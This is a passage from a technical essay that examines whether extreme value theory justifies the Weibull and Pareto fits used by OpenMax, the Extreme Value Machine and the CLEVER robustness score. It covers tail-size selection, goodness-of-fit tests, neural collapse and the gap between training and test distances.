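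A shared factor is thus harmless if new inputs share it too. The network's random initial weights are one example, because training images and new images pass through the same network. How the training images were collected may matter more. If they all came from one website or one type of camera, their distances share an influence that may be absent or different for new images.

Suppose the distances, in standardised units, have a correlation of 0.1 because of such a factor, with Z_0 = −1 for the training images and Z_0 = 1 for the new ones. If 20 of 1,224 training images (1.6%) exceed a threshold, about 7% of new images from the same class would exceed it. The training sample would not reveal this, because its distances look like independent draws from a slightly shifted distribution.

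I think trained features mostly resemble exchangeable draws whose shared factor is fixed, with some clusters of near-duplicates. If so, dependence does not rule out an extreme value fit to a class's distances, but the fit rests on less information than the number of distances in the tail suggests, and it applies only to inputs that arise under the same circumstances as the training images. Separately, the weights have adapted to the training images and not to new ones, so distances can differ between the two sets even if all the images come from the same source.

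We could measure a shared factor by collecting several separate samples of a class, training a network on each and comparing the average distances. If distances have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, the average over 1,224 images should have a standard deviation of about 0.03 across samples. If the correlation between distances is 0.1, that standard deviation should be about 0.32. We could then pass all the samples through one frozen network to see whether the factor comes from the images or from the network.

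### Correlated coordinates

The coordinates of a single activation vector can also depend on each other. This affects the distribution of each distance but does not make the distances of different images dependent. *The Distribution Family of Similarity Distances* (Burghouts, Smeulders and Geusebroek, 2007) claims that this dependence gives the whole distribution of distances a Weibull shape, which would make a limit theorem about tails unnecessary.

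They start from the fact that a distance is a power of a sum. The squared Euclidean distance, for example, is the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. They argued that a sum of correlated terms with different distributions follows one of the three extreme value distributions, which is the Weibull if the terms are bounded. Since any positive power of a Weibull variable is also Weibull, the distance would be too.

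The first step cites *Generalised extreme value statistics and sum of correlated variables*, by the physicists Bertin and Clusel. They start from the fact that the largest of N positive values equals the smallest value plus all the gaps between successive values. For exponential draws, these terms are independent and exponential, with means 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/N. Their sum, minus log N, therefore tends to a Gumbel distribution. Bertin and Clusel extend this to other sums, but only for variables whose joint density has one particular form, and only in the limit of many terms. Burghouts and colleagues applied the result to any correlated terms with different distributions, and to any finite number of them.

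A counterexample shows that this fails. Let the term for coordinate i be c_i·V, where the constants c_i are all different and V is a single random number between 0 and 1. The terms are correlated, bounded and differently distributed, as the theorem requires, but their sum is a constant times V, so it has the same shape as V, which could be uniform or have two peaks. The step from bounded to Weibull also has the flaw discussed earlier. In their 2008 review, Clusel and Bertin write that for strongly correlated variables almost any reasonable function could be the limit of a sum.

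Burghouts and colleagues have since withdrawn their theorems in an erratum on the conference's page for the paper, calling their reasoning "too simple as a proof."

The erratum leaves the measurements by Burghouts and colleagues in place. They used SIFT, SPIN, GLOH and PCA-SIFT, which are hand-designed descriptions of small image regions, not deep features. They measured the distances from one random vector to 100 others, fitted a Weibull curve and applied the Anderson–Darling test, which checks whether a sample plausibly comes from a given distribution. They repeated this 1,000 times for each feature type and method of choosing regions. At the 5% level they used, a correct curve should pass about 95% of the time. The single Weibull curve passed between 12% and 98% of the time, and they attribute the low rates to distance distributions with several peaks. A mixture of two Weibull curves passed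 at least 97% of the time, but it has five free parameters for 100 distances.

They also confirmed that their assumptions held in the data. Between 95% and 99% of the differences between feature values were significantly correlated, depending on the feature. This does not support the theorem, because its conclusion does not follow from its assumptions.

The high pass rates show that a Weibull curve can describe the bulk of some distance distributions. They are weaker evidence that it is the best curve. A Weibull distribution with a shape near 3.6 is almost symmetric and hard to distinguish from a normal distribution in a sample of 100 values, and Burghouts and colleagues report no pass rates for the normal or gamma curves that earlier researchers proposed. The test also provides little evidence about the far tail, because OpenMax uses only the largest 1.6% of a class's distances, and a sample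 of 100 contains only one or two of those.

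## Estimating and testing a curve from a small tail

The limit theorems are exact only for infinitely large samples, and a class in the ImageNet version that OpenMax uses has at most about 1,300 training images. A fitted curve can therefore have an approximation error, because the sample is finite, and an estimation error, because the few values in the tail give poor estimates of its parameters. With 20 distances, the estimation error is usually much larger, except far beyond the data.

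### How quickly the limits take hold

The approximation error depends on the distribution. For the maximum of n exponential draws, the Gumbel approximation's error shrinks like 1/n, a 1979 result by Hall and Wellner, cited in *Convergence rate of extremes for the general error distribution*. For 1,300 draws, the largest error in any probability is about 0.02 percentage points.

Convergence is far slower for normal draws. Peter Hall proved, also in 1979, that the error shrinks like 1/log n and that no choice of the constants a_n and b_n improves this rate. Halving the error requires squaring the sample size, so a class of 1,300 images would have to grow to about 1.7 million.

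The upper bound of 3/log n mentioned earlier is also Hall's, but the actual error is much smaller. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, computed it for several choices of constants. For 1,000 draws, their figures imply a largest error of about 5.3 percentage points with the constants in Hall's proof and about 1.5 with their own. With ten billion draws, the error under their constants is still 0.5 points. The error shrinks even more slowly with the usual textbook constants. Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, proved that the largest error with those constants behaves like (log log n)²/(16e · log n), and a direct calculation for 1,300 draws gives almost 5 points. Fitting a curve means choosing the constants that suit the data, so 1.5 points is the fairest figure for a class of this size.

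OpenMax uses exceedances, so we also need the error for those. Suppose again that a class's distances are normally distributed, so that OpenMax's threshold lies 2.14 standard deviations above the mean. An exponential curve with the correct average exceedance gives the share of the tail beyond any point to within 2.4 percentage points. Farther out, the absolute error is tiny but the relative error is large:

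| Distance above the threshold, in standard deviations | True share of the tail beyond | Share according to the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.37% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.023% |

The slow convergence is therefore harmless for distances like those in the training set, but it matters for anyone who reads very small probabilities off the curve.

Squaring the distances sometimes brings their tail closer to its limit. *Moments convergence of powered normal extremes* (2016) cites another of Hall's results, that the square of a normal maximum converges to its Gumbel limit at a rate of 1/(log n)², while every other power converges at the slower rate of 1/log n. If one normal direction dominates the distance, the local index at OpenMax's threshold is −0.12 for the distance and 0.03 for its square, which is much closer to the limit of 0. If 1,000 directions contribute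 equally, squaring only moves the local index from −0.14 to −0.13.

### What 20 distances can establish

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a GPD, chooses the parameters under which the observed exceedances are most probable. In large samples, its estimate of ξ has a standard error of about

(1 + ξ)/√k,

where k is the tail size, provided ξ is above −1/2. For ξ = 0 and k = 20, the standard error is 0.22, so about 95% of estimates would fall between −0.44 and 0.44. This range includes clearly bounded tails, exponential tails and quite heavy power laws. If the true tail were a power law with α = 4, so that ξ = 0.25, a test at the 5% level would reject ξ = 0 only about a quarter of the time. A standard error of 0.05 would take 400 exceedances, which is a third of the class.

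The Weibull shape κ looks easier to estimate. If the starting point of the curve is known and the distances follow a Weibull distribution, its standard error is about 0.78/√k of its value, or 17% for 20 distances. If the true κ is 1, most estimates from 20 distances would fall between about 0.7 and 1.3. The error is smaller because choosing a Weibull curve assumes the type of tail instead of estimating it from the data.

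Uncertainty in ξ leads to much larger uncertainty about distant inputs. If the exceedances are exponential with mean s, the true share of the tail more than 5s above the threshold is 0.67%. When the estimate of ξ is one standard error too high, the estimate of the scale tends to be too low by a matching amount, and the fitted share is 1.9%. When the estimate of ξ is one standard error too low, the fitted share is 0.002%. These shares differ by a factor of about 1,000, yet errors of this size in ξ are common when fitting 20 values.

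OpenMax is fairly insensitive to this error. An activation of 10 falls to 0.19 in one case and 0.0002 in the other, and the system will usually reject the input either way. The error matters more if someone uses the score as a probability or sets a very strict cut-off on it.

Pooling the tail distances across classes would give a much better estimate of ξ. The 1,000 ImageNet classes together have 20,000 tail distances for each crop. If all classes had the same ξ but different scales, the standard error would fall to about 0.007. That many distances would also be enough to check whether a shared ξ is plausible.

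### How the methods chose their tail sizes

Bendale and Boult suggest choosing the tail size by a grid search on training images and a sample of images from unknown classes. The search maximises the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of accepted inputs that the system labels correctly) with recall (the share of known-class inputs that it labels correctly). They found that with larger tails, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images but also more images from known classes. The F-measure fell beyond a tail size of 20.

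We would expect this pattern even if extreme value theory had nothing to do with the distances. A fit to 20 distances covers the farthest 1.6% of a class, while a fit to 100 covers the farthest 8%, so more ordinary members get substantial Weibull scores. The tail size therefore sets the sensitivity, and choosing it by F-measure finds the setting that suits the mix of known and unknown images used in the search. This provides no evidence that the distances beyond the chosen threshold follow the fitted curve.

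Rudd and colleagues also chose the tail size for the Extreme Value Machine by performance on held-out known classes. On a dataset of letters, they chose 75, which they give as 0.5% of the 15,000 training examples. Their experiment trained on only 15 of the 26 letters, so 75 was nearer 0.9% of the data it used. On ImageNet, they ran an automated search of 50 trials with tail sizes between 100 and 32,000. They multiplied the winning value by 1.5, because cross-validation had left a third of the data out of each trial, and arrived at 33,998, about half of the 64,817 training points in the first batch.

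They acknowledge that "EVT provides no principled means of selecting the tail size," but they also report that this setting accounts for most of the variation in the machine's performance.

Rudd and colleagues call the ImageNet value "surprising and counter-intuitive" but defend it, arguing that points can lie on a boundary in many more directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions than in one with 16. Dividing the tail size by the number of dimensions and the number of classes gives 0.17 for ImageNet, and they report the same figure for letters.

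The agreement is weaker than it looks. For letters, the calculation gives 75/(16 × 26) = 0.18 with all 26 classes, but 0.31 with only the 15 that the system trained on. The rule is also based on only two datasets, and Rudd and colleagues devised it after seeing both results.

More importantly, the rule ignores the number of training points. With 50 classes and 4,096 dimensions, it requires about 34,000 distances, even if each class has only 500 images and the whole training set has 25,000. Extreme value theory requires the tail to be a small share of the sample. A higher dimension changes the shape of the limiting curve, but the nearer half of all distances are still not extremes. As the discussion of small distances showed, high dimensions also make the limit harder to reach, so the tail should be a smaller share of the data.

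The large tail makes the estimates very stable. With 33,998 values, the formula for the Weibull shape gives a standard error of 0.4%, although overlap between distances would make the true error larger. But the fit then precisely describes the bulk of the distances. Even if it separates known and unknown inputs well, that would not be evidence for extreme value theory.

Vignotto and Engelke treat the tail size k as a compromise. A large k biases the estimate by including values that the limit theorem does not describe, and a small k makes it noisy. They trained their GPD classifier on clinical data from 6,416 healthy patients and tried tail sizes from 0.25% to 10% of the distances. It performed well across a wide range of tail sizes and best at fairly small ones. They kept the tail size with the best results in a test that included sick patients as the unknown class, so the test results influenced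 this choice too.

### Plots for choosing a threshold

Statisticians usually choose a threshold by looking for the point beyond which the data behave as the theorem predicts, which requires no unknown inputs.

A mean-excess plot shows the average exceedance over a threshold u for many values of u. If the exceedances over some threshold follow a GPD with ξ below 1 and scale s, then the average exceedance over a threshold v higher is

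(s + ξv)/(1 − ξ).

This is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), which is 0 for an exponential tail, −1/2 for uniform draws, and 1/3 for a power law with α = 4. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight.

A stability plot shows the fitted ξ for many thresholds. Above a suitable threshold, the estimates should differ only by chance, because a GPD keeps the same ξ when the threshold rises. But a fitted κ may drift with the threshold even when the tail is perfectly regular.

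Both plots are hard to read with a sample of this size. The table shows what would happen with 1,224 normally distributed distances, for which the limiting ξ is 0.

| Tail size | Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Local index at the threshold | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.98 | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.39 | −0.25 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 1.74 | −0.19 | 0.11 |
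| 20 | 2.14 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.40 | −0.12 | 0.28 |

An estimate from 200 distances would be precise but far from the limit, while one from 20 would be closer but too noisy to distinguish from zero. No row has both a small bias and a small error. A stability plot would show the estimate drifting steadily towards zero until noise hides the trend.

The plots would still be useful for OpenMax because they can show gross problems. For example, if 20 unusual images lay far from the rest of a class, the mean-excess plot would bend sharply where the ordinary images begin. Plotting many classes together, each on its own scale, would reduce the noise.

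### Testing whether a curve fits

A quantile plot compares the sorted tail distances with the values the fitted curve predicts. The points lie close to a straight line if the curve fits, and the far end of the plot shows whether the largest distances are bigger or smaller than predicted.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reduces the comparison to one number, D, which is the largest gap at any distance between the share of the sample up to that distance and the share that the curve predicts. The test rejects the curve if D is larger than chance would explain. For 20 values and a curve chosen in advance, D exceeds 0.29 in 5% of samples if the curve is correct.

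This limit is wrong when the curve's parameters are estimated from the same 20 values, because fitting pulls the curve towards the sample and tends to make D smaller than it would be for a curve chosen in advance. For a Weibull curve with fitted shape and scale, the correct 5% limit is about 0.19. An analyst who uses 0.29 will almost never reject a correct curve, but will also accept many wrong ones. The p-value, which is the probability of a D at least as large as the observed one if the curve is correct, will be much too high.

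To get a valid p-value, we can draw many samples of 20 from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to each one, and see how often its D exceeds the D of the real data. We can also test the curve on distances that were not used to fit it, as Szatkownik and colleagues did for nearest-neighbour distances.

Even a valid test has little power with 20 values. Suppose we fit an exponential curve to exceedances from a power law with α = 4. In a large sample, the fitted and true distribution functions differ by at most about 7 percentage points, but the 5% limit for 20 values is about 23 points. We would need about 270 values to bring the limit down to 7 points. For the normal distances in the previous table, the largest difference is 2.4 points, which would require about 2,000 values. A test that accepts the curve for 20 distances is therefore weak evidence that the curve is right, and even weaker evidence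 about inputs beyond the largest distance.

As calculated earlier, if libMR shifts the distances by a constant much larger than the tail's spread, the fitted curve puts 32% of its probability below the threshold, where there are no tail values. This exceeds both limits, so the test would usually detect the misfit with 20 distances. If the constant equals the average exceedance, the curve puts 16% below the threshold, and the test would often miss the misfit.

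Testing many classes would make up for much of each test's low power. If the curves were right for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a valid 5% test would reject about 50 of them, give or take 7. If the curves were wrong and the test detected this only 10% of the time, it would reject about 100, which would be very unlikely by chance. The papers that introduced OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine don't report such a test or a quantile plot. Both evaluate how well the complete system classifies and rejects inputs, not whether the curve fits.

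### CLEVER, an extreme value fit with plenty of data

The closest published tests inside deep networks concern gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score for how much someone must change an input before a network labels it differently. CLEVER is a useful comparison for OpenMax because its sampling avoids several of the problems with class distances.

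Let g(x) be the network's output for the predicted class minus its output for some other class. The network switches to that other class only if g falls below zero. Suppose g changes by at most L per unit of distance within a ball of radius R around the input x₀. Then any change to the input that causes the switch must have a size of at least g(x₀)/L or R, whichever is smaller. For example, if g(x₀) is 3, L is 10 and R is at least 0.3, the change must have a size of at least 0.3. The smallest L that satisfies this bound is called the local Lipschitz constant, and it equals the largest gradient norm (the steepest slope) in the ball.

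Finding this maximum exactly is infeasible for large networks, so Weng and colleagues estimate it. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the gradient norm at each point, and keep the largest from each batch. They then fit a reversed Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper endpoint as L.

The draws are independent by construction and the 500 values are true block maxima, so the theorem on maxima is the right one to use. But the step from this theorem to the reversed Weibull has the flaw described earlier. Weng and colleagues argue that the limit must have a finite endpoint because the gradient norm is bounded. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describes the same estimation step.

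Their appendix gives a counterexample, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions, so its gradient norm takes only finitely many values. As in the earlier example of test scores, the maximum therefore has no extreme value limit. A large network has so many regions that the distribution may look smooth at any realistic sample size, but the theorem still does not guarantee the form of the curve.

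The fit can also be wrong when the distribution is smooth and bounded. The earlier counterexample, F(x) = 1 − exp(−x/(1 − x)), has its endpoint at 1. The maximum of 1,024 draws is typically about 0.87, where the local index is −0.25. A reversed Weibull curve that matches the tail there has its endpoint near 0.94. Using that endpoint as the estimate of L makes L about 6% too low and the robustness score about 7% too high.

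Weng and colleagues checked their fits with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same 500 maxima they had used for fitting. They took a p-value above 0.05 to mean that the reversed Weibull fits well. Across 11 networks and six combinations of target class and distance measure, between 93.3% and 100% of the images passed, and 59 of the 66 pass rates were at least 99%.

These rates are suspiciously high. A valid test at the 5% level rejects a correct curve 5% of the time, so it would pass 100 images in a row with a probability of only about 0.6%. The rates are most likely high because estimating the parameters from the same data made the p-values too large. The test is also a weak check on the endpoint, since D usually reflects differences in the middle of the distribution.

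Comparing the scores with actual attacks is a more direct check. If an attack succeeds with a change of size δ, the smallest successful change is at most δ, so a CLEVER score above δ is too high and the fit underestimated L. For Inception-v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, the Euclidean score exceeded the size of the change found by a strong attack for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, even though every image had passed the goodness-of-fit test. The scores were too high for at most 4% of the images on the other two ImageNet networks. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small, but stronger attacks could only reveal more errors.

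Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected more broadly that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He considers a vulnerable network with an extra first layer that rounds each input value up to the next step. The rounding barely changes the network's answers but makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. CLEVER's random points will all have zero gradient, so the network looks extremely robust.

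The rounded function jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and falls outside CLEVER's assumptions. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very steep, narrow ramp. The function then satisfies the assumptions, but he can make the chance of sampling a ramp as small as he likes by narrowing the ramps. He adds that rounding inside a computer can cause similar failures with no warning from CLEVER.

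Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is meant for people who know how their network processes its input. These users can ignore the rounding layer and take the gradient of the rest of the network at the rounded input. With this procedure, adding a rounding layer to an ImageNet network did not raise the scores. For the easiest target class, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102.

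The reply works when the user knows which layer hides the steep slopes, but it doesn't answer the statistical part of the objection, which applies even when no one has hidden them deliberately. If the steepest region fills one billionth of the ball, all 512,000 random points will miss it 99.95% of the time, and the gradients at those points may show no sign of it. Taking somewhat more samples will not reveal the problem either. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500, but this shows only that the estimate is stable.

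OpenMax requires less extrapolation than CLEVER, since its scores are close to 1 at distances not far beyond the training data and it does not need to estimate an endpoint. But it has the same difficulty with rare cases, and it cannot draw more data at will. If one in 2,000 images of a class shows the object in an unusual setting, a training set of 1,300 images will contain no such image about half the time. The 20 largest distances then provide no information about how far such images lie from the class mean.

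## Distances on training data and on new data

A training set can miss rare images. Its distances can also mislead for ordinary images, because the network was trained on them. The network usually puts these images closer to their class means than new images of the same classes, so a curve that fits the training distances perfectly may still lead to too many known inputs being rejected.

### Why training shortens the distances

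Classifiers are usually trained to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. The loss on an image keeps falling as the output for its own class rises above the others, even after the network labels the image correctly. Continued training therefore tends to pull every training image towards the typical pattern for its class, including images that look nothing like the rest of the class. A new image moves towards that pattern only to the extent that it resembles the training images.

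A linear model can put every training image at zero distance from its class mean. If the model has more input measurements than training images, and no image's measurements are a weighted sum of the others', then some choice of weights outputs exactly 1 for each training image's own class and 0 for every other class. All the training images of a class then share one activation vector, which is also the class mean. This works for any labels, even random ones, so the zero distances can't be used to predict where new images will fall. Deep networks can behave similarly. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that training images cluster tightly by label even when the labels are random.

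*STOOD-X methodology* (2025) describes a test for unknown inputs based on distances between features. It argues that training and test images come from the same distribution, and that their features therefore do too, "since f has been trained with these data", where f is the network. The first claim is reasonable, but the second can fail because the network was trained on one set and not the other. The features would share a distribution if we had fixed the network before drawing either set.

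A smaller effect arises because the class mean is computed from the training images. Even if training the network had no effect, a new image's average squared distance from the mean of n training images would be larger than a training image's by a factor of (1 + 1/n)/(1 − 1/n). This lengthens distances by less than 0.1% for the class with 1,224 images and by about 5% for a class with 20.

### Neural collapse

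Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of image networks on seven datasets. They trained each network for 300 or 350 passes through the data, well past the point where it labelled nearly every training image correctly. The activation vectors of each class clustered more tightly around the class mean, and the distances between class means became more nearly equal. They named this pattern neural collapse.

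A simple measure of collapse is the ratio

V = (average squared distance of images from their class mean) / (average squared distance of class means from their overall mean).

Full collapse means V = 0. Papyan and colleagues used a related measure that also accounts for direction. They computed it one layer before the outputs that OpenMax uses, but the last layer is a linear map, so identical input vectors give identical outputs.

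V is relative to the distance between classes, so it can fall while the raw distances grow, if the class means move apart faster. A falling V therefore doesn't show that the distances that OpenMax fits are shrinking. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fully connected networks with six hidden layers. The direction-adjusted measure fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on the training set, while a different measure of the variability within classes rose. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this second measure ended at 5.3 times its initial value.

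Collapse is also often incomplete. According to *MahaVar* (2026), the full pattern takes prolonged training after the training error reaches zero, although the trend appears earlier in many kinds of network. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that, in the networks of Papyan and colleagues, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. We therefore shouldn't assume that training distances vanish in the ImageNet networks to which Bendale and Boult applied OpenMax, but a much milder contraction is enough to cause problems for the Weibull fits.

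### How far new images lie from the class mean

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) also measured V on test images. They trained several networks on five image datasets until the training error was zero and the loss was close to zero. V came close to zero on many, but not all, of the training sets and stayed clearly above zero on every test set. They plot the gap but don't give training-to-test ratios in the text.

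Their measure probably understates the gap that matters for OpenMax. It uses the spread of test images around their own mean, while OpenMax measures distances from the training mean. The average squared distance of test images from the training mean is larger by the squared distance between the two means.

The test accuracies that Papyan and colleagues report give another way to estimate the gap. After collapse, the network in effect assigns each image to the nearest class mean, and they found that this held increasingly well for test images too. A misclassified test image must then be at least as close to another class's mean as to its own, so its distance from its own mean is at least half the distance between the two. On CIFAR-100, their ResNet got 33.8% of the test images wrong. If all the class means are equally far apart, V measured from the training means is therefore at least 0.17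 for new images, even if every correctly classified image is exactly at its class mean.

More training data narrows the gap. When Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, V fell on the test set and rose on the training set. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) gives theoretical support, proving that the within-class variance in the training data differs from that in the whole population by at most order 1/√n for n images per class. Halving this bound takes four times as many images, but the rate alone doesn't determine how large the gap is at 1,300 images per class. For well-separated classes, *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that a particular training procedure gives both approximate collapse and a small test error.

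The main evidence against a large gap comes from networks that had not collapsed. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and the language model BERT on two text datasets. It found no strong sign of collapse, even after more than three times the standard number of training steps. The collapse measure on training data was within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data, which the paper treats as comparable. That was close enough for the paper's purpose of testing whether collapse explains biased classifiers. It is a very loose limit for a Weibull fit, because a factor of ten in variance is a factor of about 3.2 in distance.

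### What a 10% gap does to false rejections

Suppose a class's activation vectors are normally distributed, varying independently and equally in 100 directions and hardly at all in any others. We set a distance cut-off that 1% of the training images exceed. If the standard deviation of new images is 10% larger in every direction, about 19% of them exceed the cut-off.

The effect is large because distances in many dimensions are nearly equal. If the training spread is 1 in each direction, the distances average about 10 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the cut-off is at 11.65. Distances for new images average 11, which is close to the cut-off. The table shows how the false rejection rate depends on the number of directions and on the extra spread, with the cut-off set so that 1% of training images exceed it.

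| Directions in which the class varies | New spread 5% larger | 10% larger | 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 5.8% | 19% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The relative error is larger for stricter cut-offs. With 100 directions and a 10% gap, a cut-off set to reject 10% of known images rejects 54%, about five times as many as intended, and one set to reject 0.01% rejects 1.4%, about 140 times as many.

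All these figures assume that we know the distribution of the training distances exactly, so a better tail model could not improve them. A generalized Pareto fit with the right ξ, a well-chosen threshold and thousands of exceedances would estimate the training cut-off more precisely, but the distances of 19% of new images would still exceed it. To correct for this, we would need to know how much longer the new distances are, and we can't learn that from the training distances.

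With the same numbers, 1.6% of the class's training images exceed the threshold in OpenMax's fit, but 24% of new ones would. An exponential curve that matched the training tail would give a score above 0.95 to about 0.08% of training images, but to 5% of new images.

A method can score very well on common evaluation measures even when its stated false rejection rate is wrong by a factor of 19. Many papers report FPR95, the share of unknown inputs that a method accepts when its cut-off accepts 95% of known ones. The evaluation sets this cut-off using the known test images, so it adjusts for their longer distances. AUROC, another common measure, doesn't use a cut-off.

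### Dropping misclassified examples

Bendale and Boult fit only correctly classified training images, which leaves out 76 of the 1,300 images in the example class. If all 76 lie farther from the class mean than the other images, then 96 of the 1,300, or 7.4%, lie beyond OpenMax's threshold, compared with 1.6% of the correctly classified images. The AlexNet they used misclassifies a much larger share of new images, labeling only about 57.1% of the ImageNet validation images correctly.

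This choice is defensible. OpenMax compares a new image mainly with the class that the network ranks first, which is the wrong class for a misclassified lizard. Rejecting that lizard prevents a mistake, and Bendale and Boult observed that OpenMax often rejects images that the network had misclassified. But the lizard still belongs to a known class, so a high score here indicates a recognition error, not an unknown class.

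Considering only correctly classified images can also reduce the gap in distance between training and new images. A network labels many difficult training images correctly only because it trained on them, and these stay in the fit. It gets many difficult new images wrong, so the correctly classified new images are mostly easy ones, which probably lie closer to the mean. This may partly explain why Bendale and Boult found that OpenMax had only a "modest impact" on the share of known images classified correctly. If AlexNet's correctly classified new images had been much farther from the mean than its training images, OpenMax should have rejected a large share of them.

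Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *C²T-OpenMax*, select signals more strictly. Their system recognises WiFi devices by small imperfections in their signals, and it trains partly on signals altered to imitate other environments. They compute class means only from signals for which the network gives the correct device a probability above 0.8, and fit Weibull distributions to the largest 5% of these signals' distances. They argue that uncertain signals shift the class mean and stretch the tail, so that the system accepts unknown devices too easily.

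They also add a center loss, which penalizes each signal's squared distance from its class centre during training. In the setting with the largest share of unknown devices, the two changes together raised AUROC by 0.0887 over OpenMax with the same altered signals.

Both changes shorten the training distances used to fit the curve. The center loss does so directly, but the distances for new signals need not shrink by the same amount. The screening removes altered signals that may resemble those the system will receive in a new place. A narrower curve rejects more unknown devices but also more known ones, so the improvement in AUROC shows better separation between known and unknown devices, not that the scores are accurate for new signals from known devices.

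### Outlying training features

A few unusual training images can instead make the curve too wide. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divided ImageNet training features into typical ones near the centre and extreme ones far from it. The extreme features were on average closer to some unknown images than to new known ones. Methods that measure distance to training points can therefore accept an unknown image because it lies near an extreme training image.

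Their remedy is to clip the training vectors. For each coordinate, they compute how far every training vector deviates from the overall mean, choose a percentile of these deviations as a limit, and move any value beyond the limit back to it. On iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs used as unknown images close to the known classes, clipping lowered the FPR95 of the plain nearest-neighbour distance by 5.65 points. Across five sets of unknown images, it lowered the average FPR95 of the strongest method they tested from 27.88% to 25.29%. Results were worse when they clipped too much or hardly at all.

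Liu and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour and similar scores, not Weibull fits. Outliers should still affect OpenMax strongly because it uses only the 20 largest distances. Suppose 19 of the 20 exceedances average s and the other is 20s. The average of all 20 is 1.95s, so one image nearly doubles the scale of an exponential fit. For an input 3s above the threshold, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.79.

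This error can partly cancel the gap between training and new data. In the example with 100 directions, the outlier would cut the share of new known images that score above 0.95 from 5% to about 0.6%, but it would also lower the scores of unknown images. How much of the gap it cancels depends on a single training image, so the effect would vary arbitrarily from class to class.

Clipping as Liu and colleagues do it could therefore harm a Weibull fit. They clip the training vectors but not the new ones, which shortens the training distances further. This doesn't matter much for a nearest-neighbour method, because its cut-off comes from known images outside the training set. But OpenMax fits its curve to the training distances, so it would reject more known images.

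### Fitting on held-out data

The direct remedy is to fit the curve to the distances of held-out images, which the network did not train on. These distances already include any gap between training and new data, so the gap needs no separate estimate.

ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, of which AlexNet labels about 29 correctly, so the 20 largest distances would be 70% of the sample and not a tail. For 20 distances to make up the same 1.6% as before, we would need about 2,140 held-out images per class, which is more than any class contains. Taking images from the training set would also leave fewer for training the network, and Hui and colleagues' results suggest that this would widen the gap.

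There are cheaper ways to use a small held-out set:

- **Correct the scale.** In the 100-direction example, the average distance of 29 held-out images has a standard error of only 1.3%, so they would easily reveal a 10% gap. If we multiplied the training cut-off by the measured ratio, an error of one standard error either way would give a false rejection rate between about 0.6% and 1.7%, instead of 19%. This assumes that new images differ from training images only by a common factor.
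- **Pool the classes.** If we divide each held-out distance by its class's typical distance, the 1,000 classes together give about 28,500 distances, and 1.6% of these is about 470. That is enough to estimate ξ with a standard error of about 0.05, if the rescaled tails are alike.
- **Count.** If a new image and the 29 held-out images come from the same distribution, the chance that the new one is the farthest is 1 in 30. This needs no curve, and it is the idea behind conformal p-values, but it can't set a false rejection rate below 3.3% from one class alone.

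Vignotto and Engelke set their cut-offs by treating each training point as new, leaving it out of the distance calculation. This was sound for their letter and clinical measurements because no network had trained on the data. With deep features, the method is not a substitute for using new data, because the omitted point would still have influenced the network's weights.

Published versions of OpenMax make less use of held-out data. Bendale and Boult used it to choose the tail size, a single number for all 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues used validation signals from known devices to choose their final rejection threshold. Both fitted the curves to training data. A threshold chosen on validation data can correct the overall false rejection rate, but classes with a larger than average gap between training and new distances will still have more of their members rejected. Zhang and colleagues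 say they chose their threshold by classification accuracy. Rejecting more signals can never raise accuracy on known devices, so this rule would favour rejection only with some further requirement.

Bisgin and colleagues multiply the training distances by a constant before the fit, which they say allows for more compact classes. If the constant applies only to the training distances, it moves the whole curve outwards and could offset a gap between training and new distances. If it also applies to new distances, the fitted scale should cancel most of its effect.

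None of this directly compares a curve fitted to training distances with one fitted to held-out distances in the same network, and Bendale and Boult don't report such a comparison. A simple test would be to fit both curves, then count how many images in a third set of known images have distances above each curve's 1% cut-off. A rate near 1% for both would show that the gap is harmless for that network, while a rate near 19% for the training curve would match a 10% gap in 100 directions.

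Held-out data also have to come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Zhang and colleagues developed their system with signals from two locations and tested it at seven others. A curve fitted to held-out signals from the first two locations would account for the effect of training on the distances, but not for the change of location.

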